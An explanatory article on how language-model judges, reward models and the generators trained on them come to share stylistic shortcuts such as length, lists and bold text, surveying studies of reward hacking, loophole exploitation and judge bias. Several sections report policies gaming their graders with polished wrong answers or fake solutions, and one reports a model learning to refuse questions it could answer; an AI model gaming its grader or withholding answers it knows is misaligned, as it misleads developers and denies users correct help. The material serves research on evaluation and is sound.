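# Stylistic shortcuts shared by language-model judges, reward models and the generators they score

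## Generators, judges and reward models

Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, train and test them using other models that grade their answers. Suppose a model is asked which number is larger, 3.8 or 3.11. One answer reads "3.8 is larger." The other has a heading and three numbered steps: the whole parts are equal, so the decimals decide; 11 is more than 8; therefore 3.11 is larger. It ends by saying that this is a basic rule of mathematics. The short answer is right, because 3.8 is 3.80 and eighty hundredths are more than eleven. The long answer wrongly treats the digits after the point as whole numbers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) give a simpler version of this pair as their example of a bias towards longer answers.

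To pick the short answer, a grader must work out which number is larger, or be given the correct answer, and then give that more weight than everything else in the two texts. The heading and steps are some evidence of quality, because answers that set out their steps are often better, and a grader that relies on this pattern will choose correctly on many pairs. Here it will choose the wrong answer, and a generator trained on its grades will produce more answers like that one.

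The generator is the model that writes the answers; during training, researchers call it the policy. A grader is any model that scores or compares answers. Some graders are judges, which are language models prompted to give a verdict, a score or a preference between answers. Others are reward models, which developers train on past choices between answers to give each new answer a single number.

Developers use graders in large part because they cost less than human annotators. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators about $25 an hour to compare pairs of answers for a benchmark of judges in seven languages. Each comparison took 12 minutes on average, which makes $5 a pair. The annotators also wrote their reasons on five criteria. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues ran in October 2026, gave a short explanation and a verdict for about a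 quarter of a cent.

### Preference data and the reward model

Preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer marked. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to collect them. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, ideally from a recent version of the model in training, and marks a choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have an even number of steps, which rules out a tie. Developers mostly record only which answer won and discard the strength of the preference. Many teams use a language model instead of an annotator to pick the winner, and in mathematics a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

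The answer a labeller prefers need not be correct. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less bad one, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Annotators for PRIMEAPE rated 72.4% of pairs as tied on truthfulness but only 13.8% as tied on overall quality, so in well over half the pairs they chose a better answer while seeing no difference in truthfulness. A plain preference label does not record what decided those choices.

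To turn such labels into a grader, developers take a language model, replace its text output with a small layer that gives one number, and adjust it until answers that won tend to score above answers that lost. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links scores to choices. With r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

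If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the probability that A is preferred to B is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 1 / 1.368, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability because only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 12 means nothing by itself.

Training then lowers the average penalty, −log P, over the whole dataset, where P is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and a choice of B pushes r(B) up and r(A) down. If a hurried annotator chose the long answer of the two about 3.8 and 3.11, the penalty falls as that answer's score rises. The formula has no term for the annotator's reason, so the model can learn to reward any feature that winners have more often than losers, including length.

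### What developers use graders for

Reward models are used mainly in training. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies such training by whether the reward comes from people's choices, another model's choices, or a program that checks the result, such as unit tests for code. Judges can also supply the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a judge marked each criterion on a list for each medical or scientific question as met or unmet, and the policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

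Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged. It samples N answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest grade. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Suppose fifteen of sixteen samples say 3.8 and the last is the long argument for 3.11. A user who drew one sample would very likely get the right answer, but a grader that overrates numbered steps would pick the wrong one. Raising N, like training for longer against the same reward, increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the process pushes answers towards a higher grade.

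Graders also rank finished models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set a pattern that many benchmarks have followed. Their MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores every reply out of ten, and a model's result is the average over its 160 replies.

A judge used as a safety check labels an answer "safe" or "unsafe", and that verdict may decide whether the user receives the answer. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) studies the same arrangement for factual claims, where a claim accepted by a panel of cheap judges gets no further verification. In this kind of gate, wrongly accepting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because someone can still recheck a rejected claim, but an accepted one has already passed the last check.

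### Scores, comparisons and reference answers

A grader can score answers one at a time or compare two side by side. Reward models score each answer separately, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, and the higher number marks the preferred answer. Judges can do either, and Zheng and colleagues discuss the trade-offs. Comparison picks up small differences that separate scores may miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Separate scoring takes fewer judgments, but the scores tend to drift when developers change the judge.

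Judges that compare two answers can be swayed by the order in which the answers appear. The MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction to ignore order, but Zheng and colleagues found that, on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 24%. They therefore asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Lukassen and colleagues report that language-model judges of 2026 hardly react to order. Typed decision models, a cheap new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, are still sensitive to it.

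Developers also choose whether to give the judge the right answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the judge receives the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns a verdict on whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. A reference-free judge receives only the question and the candidate. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such a judge can assess only whether the answer looks correct.

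A judge's ability to solve a problem is a poor safeguard against misgrading answers to it. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it passed a wrong answer as correct. It misjudged even an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve each problem before grading cut the failures to 6, but in many cases its working repeated the mistake in the answers it was grading. The failures fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate prompt, where it could not see the candidate answers, and then gave it that solution as a reference.

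### Counting a grader's mistakes

For a grader that accepts or rejects answers, the false-positive rate is the share of flawed answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Take an invented batch of 100 answers:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Flawed answers | 15 | 45 | 60 |

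The false-positive rate is 15/60, or 25%, and the false-negative rate is 4/40, or 10%. The grader accepts 51 of the 100 answers, although only 40 of the 100 are correct. Zhou calls this difference, 11 points here, the judge–truth gap. It depends on the generator as well as the grader. If only 20 of the 100 answers were correct, the same grader with the same error rates would accept 18 correct answers and 20 flawed ones, and the gap would grow to 18 points.

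Published error figures need some care because their denominators and terms differ. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of its three best judges' errors were acceptances of an incorrect answer, but this figure doesn't show how often the judges erred. For GPT-4o-mini on science questions, Mahmoud and colleagues list 19.8% false positives, 4.4% false negatives and 75.8% agreement with a panel of stronger judges. These sum to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts, and the false-positive rate among criteria that the panel rejected must be higher than 19.8%. Zhou and Lin treat the judge as a detector of corrupted claims, so they count an accepted false claim as a false negative rather than a false positive.

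### What makes a feature a shortcut

An error rate does not show why a grader went wrong. One possible cause is a style shortcut, a surface feature such as length, headings or an assured tone that raises a grade without a matching gain in quality. But length can also reflect real quality. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the user asks for three ways in which the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One reply repeats "increasing the money supply" three times with small additions. The other has a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 reasonably preferred the second reply, which is longer because it covers more, though GPT-4 also called it accurate when it wrongly has interest rates rising as the Fed buys bonds. A correlation between length and grades therefore does not prove bias, because the longer replies may be better.

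Wang and colleagues hypothesize that graders have such biases because a single score cannot capture everything people want from an answer, so it ends up reflecting easily measured traits such as verbosity and formatting. Zheng and colleagues were early in naming two of the resulting biases in judges. Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. Self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology, is its tendency to favour its own answers, which other researchers call self-preference. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to settle whether self-enhancement bias was real.

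The most direct of three tests for separating a shortcut from real quality is to rewrite an answer so that its style changes and its content stays fixed. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that five points became ten. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. Judges sometimes change a verdict when the same prompt is repeated, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that change on a repeat. If 12 verdicts in 100 change after the rewrite and 5 change on a repeat, the excess is 7. They also pad the better answer in some trials and the worse one in others, because a judge that penalizes padding will look accurate if only the worse answers are padded. The test's weakness is that a language model usually does the rewriting and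 may alter more than style. Lukassen and colleagues concede that an emotional rewrite can also affect an answer's clarity, which a fair judge should consider.

Judges can also be compared with human raters. If a judge picks the longer of two answers more often than people do on the same pairs, the difference is a sign of bias, and Mikhailov and colleagues test judges this way. The overall rate of agreement with people is a cruder measure. On MT-Bench pairs where neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. In PRIMEAPE, the best of twelve judges matched the annotators 68.8% of the time, compared with 66% for always giving the most common label. People also take shortcuts, so when annotators and judges both overrate a confident wrong answer, comparing them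 does not reveal the bias.

Known correct answers can show whether a rise in a judge's grades reflects better answers. For every question, Zhou checked whether the final answer exactly matched an independent solution, and neither the judge nor the training used this check. If the judge's pass rate rises while the number of matches stays the same, the answers have not improved. The method works only where there is an answer key or a set of unit tests. No answer key exists for whether an explanation would help a lay reader, and in such cases style may be part of what makes the explanation good.

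## How graders and generators come to favour the same style

Graders and generators often favour the same style because developers pretrain both on similar text, fit both to the same preference data, and train the generator on the grader's scores. This overlap matters because a grader that overrates numbered steps does little harm if the generator rarely writes them.

### The same preference data

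Developers can use preference data to train a reward model that grades the generator, or they can train the generator directly by making the winning answer in each pair more likely relative to the losing one. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which is about the spread of one rhetorical figure in research writing, describes both uses. If the winning answers have more headings than the losing ones, the generator learns to write headings either way.

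Human raters chose the preferred responses in the open datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Language-model judges of roughly GPT-4's class chose them for UltraFeedback and for the data behind the Tülu 3 models, so models trained on those datasets learn the judges' preferences. If an evaluator later ranks these models with a similar judge, they have already been trained towards the kind of response it favours.

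*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compared an English and a multilingual reward model, which had learned from different preference data, by using each to train a copy of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training against the English reward model increased markdown formatting and made answers much longer, well past the lengths that reward model had seen in its own training. Training against the multilingual one made answers slightly shorter. The paper advises anyone who assembles preference data to check how features such as length and formatting are distributed in it.

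More preference pairs of the same kind may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same preferences equally well, however large the dataset. If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, a reward for quality and a reward for length will fit the labels about equally well.

### Training on the grader's scores

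Training on a grader's scores can give a generator preferences that it did not share with the grader at the start. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues give the policy that does best on this objective:

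new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of old probability × exp(reward/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When β is large, reward/β is close to zero for every answer, so every multiplier exp(reward/β) is close to 1 and the policy stays near its starting point. As β shrinks, the multipliers spread apart and probability moves to the answers with the highest scores, so a smaller β means more optimisation pressure.

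In an invented example, a generator's answers are correct or wrong, and plain or polished. Polished answers have headings, numbered steps and an assured tone. The grader gives 0.2 for correctness and 1.0 for polish, and β is 0.5.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Share before × exp(reward/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 45% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 20% |
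| Correct, polished | 15% | 1.2 | 11.02 | 1.65 | 49% |
| Wrong, plain | 30% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Wrong, polished | 10% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 22% |

The fifth column adds up to 3.36, which is Z. Accuracy rises from 60% to about 69%, but the share of wrong answers that are polished also rises, from 25% to about 71%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see the improvement and miss the change in the wrong answers.

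Now suppose that a judge accepts 60% of polished wrong answers and 20% of plain ones. Before training, its false-positive rate is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. After training, the rate is 0.71 × 60% + 0.29 × 20%, or about 48%, even though the judge has not changed. Out of every 100 answers, wrong answers fall from 40 to 31, but the number of them that the judge accepts rises from 12 to 15.

Changing β moves all these figures together:

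| | Accuracy | Polished share of wrong answers | Judge's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 30% |
| β = 2 | 62% | 35% | 34% |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | 71% | 48% |
| β = 0.25 | 77% | 95% | 58% |

Best-of-N selection has much the same effect without any training. If the starting generator writes four answers and the same grader picks one, 79% of the chosen answers are correct, and 96% of the wrong ones are polished.

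The size of a grader's preference matters as well as its direction. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. If the reward for polish in the example were 0.21 instead of 1.0, the grader would still rank the four kinds of answer in the same order, so it would score the same on any test of which of two answers it prefers. But training against it would raise the share of wrong answers that are polished to only 34%.

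Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when this kind of training makes a trait more common. They study sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any trait. Call exp(reward/β) the weight of an answer, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. (Their own β is the inverse of the one here, so in their paper a larger β means more pressure.) Then:

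change in share = p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it) / Z

In the example, polished answers have an average weight of 9.57 and plain ones 1.30. The change is 0.25 × 0.75 × 8.27 / 3.36 = 0.46, so the share of polished answers rises from 25% to 71%. The formula has no term for whether the trait improves the answer. Because the weights are exponential, a few answers with very high scores can make a trait spread even when most answers that have it score poorly. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always or nearly never shows the trait, so training then changes its frequency little unless the weights differ enormously.

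According to Shapira and colleagues, optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. They trace the bias to the raters. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward will score those answers higher.

### Which shortcuts a generator finds

The formula describes where training would end with unlimited time and samples. Real training can reinforce only the answers the policy produces, so a flaw in the grader has no effect until the policy produces an answer that exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use this to predict which patterns training will reinforce sooner. Their prediction depends on a pattern's exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If a policy writes 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers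 and fools the judge half the time is wrongly rewarded about 2.6 times per step. A pattern that always fools the judge but appears in one answer in a thousand is wrongly rewarded about 0.26 times per step, so training reinforces the first much sooner.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 known types of answer that contain no real mathematics but that some judges accept as correct. The starting model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so they added them to a short round of fine-tuning before this training, at rates between 0.3% and 4%. They varied the rates so that the types the judge accepted most often were not always the ones the model produced most often.

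The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure, which the researchers had calculated before training, correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in 6, and how often the policy produced each pattern predicted it in 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one and a single factor predicted the other. The policy exploited the pattern predicted by exposure every time. In one pairing, the judge accepted the exploited pattern only 61% of the time and the other 90%, but the policy produced the exploited one several times as often. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

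Problem difficulty also mattered because of the training method. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest of its group. An accepted fake therefore gets a larger reward when the judge rejects most of the group than when it accepts most of it. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones, so the reward for an accepted fake was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems.

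Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In three of four runs with one kind of pairing, the policy later came to favour the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often. The evidence comes from one small policy, and the researchers had to plant the patterns to get any exploitation.

Style shortcuts probably don't need to be deliberately introduced into training. Chat models already write lists, long explanations and confident sentences in response to many prompts, so a grader that overrates any of these rewards it from the first step. Wang and colleagues add that surface traits are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning, which makes them an easier way to raise the score. Training can quickly make a feature more common if the generator already produces it, so it matters that the grader and generator share the shortcut.

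### What carries over to new questions

A generator could in principle learn only which particular answers its grader overrates. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested how much a policy carries over from its grader to questions it has never seen. They ran GRPO 814 times on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy had to answer a short factual question or reply "I don't know". It earned 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run used 750 training questions and tested the policy on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five open judges not much larger than the policies, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders with hand-placed mistakes.

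One artificial grader always rewarded the same 35% of wrong answers, an arbitrary set with nothing in common. After training, it rewarded 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, which is chance. The policy had memorised the rewarded mistakes for individual training questions.

Real judges gave a similar result. On training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to reward wrong answers from the policy it had trained. On new questions the difference was 3 points, about 9% as large.

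Another artificial grader followed the answer key, except that it also rewarded wrong answers of five words or more 80% of the time. Long answers spread to new questions in 8 of 8 runs. Yue and Vance put the different kinds of grading error on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| Error in the grader | Effect on new questions ÷ effect on training questions |
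|---|---|
| Rewards arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rewards wrong answers that other judges would not | 0.09 |
| Rewards wrong answers, counting mistakes the judges share | 0.26 |
| Rewards long answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A memorised mistake about one question is no use for another. Form, such as the length of an answer, carries over to new questions, where the grader is absent, because it does not depend on the question. This also helps explain why the mistakes that judges share carried over further than the mistakes of a single judge, since Yue and Vance attribute half to two thirds of the shared part to the form of the answer and the kind of question.

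What a policy learns from some questions can also carry over to others of the same kind, because it can recognise the kind. In one set of runs, a strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama then replied "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capitals that it had answered correctly before training, none of which had appeared in the training questions. When the researchers blocked that reply, it gave the right capital in 94% of these cases, so it had not lost the knowledge. Under the strictest setting, Llama also went further than its own judge, refusing to give between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted. The answers in the HelpSteer3 comparison grew longer than any the reward model had seen, which suggests that a policy can overshoot on style in the same way.

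The penalty for drift limited much of this. In one run without it, a smaller policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge rewarded that sentence.

A change of form can also be an improvement. With OLMo, one of the open judges, Llama began answering one set of questions in full sentences. Its answers became about twice as long, and roughly a third of those that had been wrong were now correct.

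Because Yue and Vance built the grader that rewarded length, their result shows that a grader's preference for length will spread, but not how strong that preference is in the judges developers use. They worked with short factual answers, so they also did not establish whether a judge's doubts about a kind of question carry over in longer, open-ended writing.

### Similar ancestry

Graders and generators can also share preferences from before any preference training. A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of the original model's leanings. They ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave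 its top scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own Gemma and Llama reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between them on words about relationships and achievement was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In their experiments, substantially reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two.

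That evidence concerns values and bears only indirectly on style. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the chat versions of Gemma and Llama gave to each possible first token of a reply to the same question. The token most skewed towards Gemma was the mark that opens bold text, ahead of "Love". The two families therefore differ in formatting as well as vocabulary, but this does not establish that a reward model built on Gemma scores bold text higher.

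How closely a judge and a policy are related can also affect what the policy picks up from the judge's scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) made a judge favour one animal, through its instructions or by fine-tuning, and had it score lists of made-up syllables or numbers written by a small policy. The rules blocked the animals' names, and the policy saw none of the judge's own writing. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the policy still became measurably more inclined towards the judge's animal. The syllable judges favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name, and the number judges favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal.

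The shifts were small, typically several per cent in how likely the policy was to name one animal relative to another. Kim and Choi built the judge in these versions on the policy's own starting model, and they detected no transfer when they used judges from the other model family. They also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and the policy's answers did pick up those traits.

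Training one model on text that another wrote or labelled links the two more directly, and may also be one reason why judges favour their own writing. Wang and colleagues observe that a policy trained on a model's preferences learns that model's approximation of what people want, including its linguistic habits and blind spots. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives a similar warning about policies that learn from judges' scores.

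A generator's style can also influence the reward model that scores it. Annotators usually compare answers from a recent version of the policy, so once that policy writes nearly everything in a polished style, most new pairs will contain two polished answers. These pairs provide little evidence of whether people would have preferred a plain answer, so training on them does little to correct a reward model's preference for polish. Wang and colleagues expect graders and policies that adapt to each other to develop shared blind spots in this way, but they present this as part of a hypothesis, not as a measured result.

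The evidence that graders and generators share a style because of preference data and training on the grader's scores is stronger than the evidence that they share it because of a common pretrained model. In the HelpSteer3 comparison, changing the preference data led the same starting model to give answers of very different lengths. Even Christian and colleagues, who argue that values persist from pretraining, regard preference training as effective at setting style and tone. If they are right, choosing a grader from a different model family will not by itself remove a shared taste for long or heavily formatted answers, because that grader may have learned the taste from the same preference data.

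## Length and formatting

Researchers noticed early that models trained on learned rewards write longer answers than the models they started from, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, in three settings. In WebGPT, people had chosen between answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, upvotes on Stack Exchange decided which of two technical answers won. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and it was given an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the losing one.

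To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, "A Long Way to Go" sorts answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compares the average reward within each band before and after training. If training only makes answers longer, more of them fall into the higher-scoring bands, but the average within each band stays the same. On the WebGPT dataset, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length.

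| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model: learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

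The band comparison is unreliable where training moved most answers out of their old bands, as it did in WebGPT and Stack. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a heavier penalty for drift. This kept the lengths closer together, and the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack probably differs because its starting answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain little by writing more.

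They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward formula is highest when the answer reaches a target length, set between 120 and 250 tokens. Prompted OpenAI models compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. Policies trained on this formula won about as often as policies trained on the learned reward.

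The judges in that comparison may also have preferred long answers, so Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest. In WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than the length-trained policy's answers but won only about half the time. Training for length therefore improved the answers in some way beyond adding words, at least according to the judges. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with fuller description. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% in WebGPT and 51% in RLCD. Still, the reward models produced hardly any improvement beyond what rewarding token count alone produced.

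The preference data only mildly favoured longer answers. Always picking the longer answer matches 56% of the labels in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But when a reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with their length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Singhal and colleagues traced the difference to the pairs on which the reward models were confident. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero throughout training, which means the model had learned little from them. When the gap was large, the model usually gave the longer answer the higher score, including in pairs it got wrong. A reward model that learns little from most of its data can end up relying on length, which is easier to learn.

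### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended the question to seven surface patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They first compared winning and losing answers in existing preference data. In about 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. In the data behind the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 chose the winners, the averages were 325 and 239. Both human voters and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

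Such counts alone cannot show a bias, because stronger models may also format more. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired answers containing a pattern with the same answers after removing it, using 200 pairs for each pattern except length. A grader unaffected by the pattern should pick each version half the time. The table gives the win rate of the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

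| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |
| Zephyr, a chat model used as a reward model | 38% | 50% | 27% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

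GPT-4 Turbo favoured every pattern, but the reward models disagreed with it and with each other. GPT-4 Turbo preferred responses with added emojis 87% of the time, while FsfairX preferred them 15% of the time. FsfairX and ArmoRM disagreed even though both were built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so a shared starting model does not determine these preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that the preferences of FsfairX and Zephyr largely matched how often the patterns appeared in their training data. Some of the preferences may be reasonable, since removing a link can remove a source.

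Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing the pattern under study from a set of 71,600 preference pairs, then trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the version with a list always won, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised that preference from 57.5% to 88%. A chat model trained against these reward models used more bold text and lists than before. This happened even with the reward model that had received no added pairs, because the chat model already used both heavily and a slight preference was enough to push it further.

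### Padded answers and naturally longer ones

The graders in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Studies of newer judges disagree, largely because their tests measure different things. Some find a clear preference for longer answers, one finds almost none, and one reports that judges prefer a concise answer to a padded version of it.

One kind of test lengthens answers without adding facts. *Judging the Judges* had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers, averaging 64 words, to about 178 words each. A judge compared the two versions of each answer and could call a tie, the expected verdict. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that always picked the longer version would score +1.

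The paper lists among its main claims that all five judges preferred the concise version, but its revised results contradict this. The original scoring confused an answer's length with its position, and the longer answer came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs. Scored by actual length, three of the five judges preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. GPT-4o's neutrality depended on the prompt. When it was asked to reason step by step, its measured preference moved from −0.04 to +0.26.

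For PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues compared the choices of language-model judges and human annotators on unedited answers from different models. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. The average was 64.9% of comparisons for the judges and 60.2% for the annotators. On overall quality, judges and annotators did not differ in how often they chose the longer answer when the two lengths were within 25% of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often.

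Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured length bias a third way, as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. They tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, on pairs from MT-Bench. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that the length bias reported in 2023 has greatly diminished.

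All five judges from the padding test also appear among the 21, and three of them judged the English part of PRIMEAPE:

| Judge | Preference for the padded version (−1 to +1) | Choice of the longer natural answer, compared with people (English) | Correlation between verdict and length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +10.8 points | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +4.8 points | 0.0025 |
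| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | not tested | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | not tested | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +9.4 points | 0.0035 |

Claude slightly disfavors padded answers, but among natural answers it chooses the longer one much more often than humans do. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favors padding but chooses the longer natural answer only slightly more often than humans do. A judge's score on one test therefore poorly predicts its score on the other.

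The padding test supports a causal claim because the extra words are the only intended difference between the two answers. If a judge prefers the longer one, it is rewarding words that add no facts. But the claim covers only the kind of padding tested. Gemini's expansions added elaboration, which some readers might find helpful. A model that writes at length on its own adds examples, caveats and mistakes as well as filler, and the test doesn't measure how much a judge overrates these additions.

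The comparison on natural answers is closer to how developers use judges, but it cannot isolate length. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content vary together in their pairs, so the 9.1 points may partly reflect other features of long answers that judges value more than people do, such as breadth or formatting.

The correlation is the hardest result to interpret. A fair judge's verdicts can correlate with length, so a correlation of zero does not show that a judge is fair. The near-zero figures are also puzzling. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple predictors using only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues' judges matched those votes on 79% to 85% of the pairs without a tie, so one would expect their verdicts to reflect some of the same pattern. The audit covers about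 541,000 judgments, but it is weaker evidence against a length shortcut than its size suggests.

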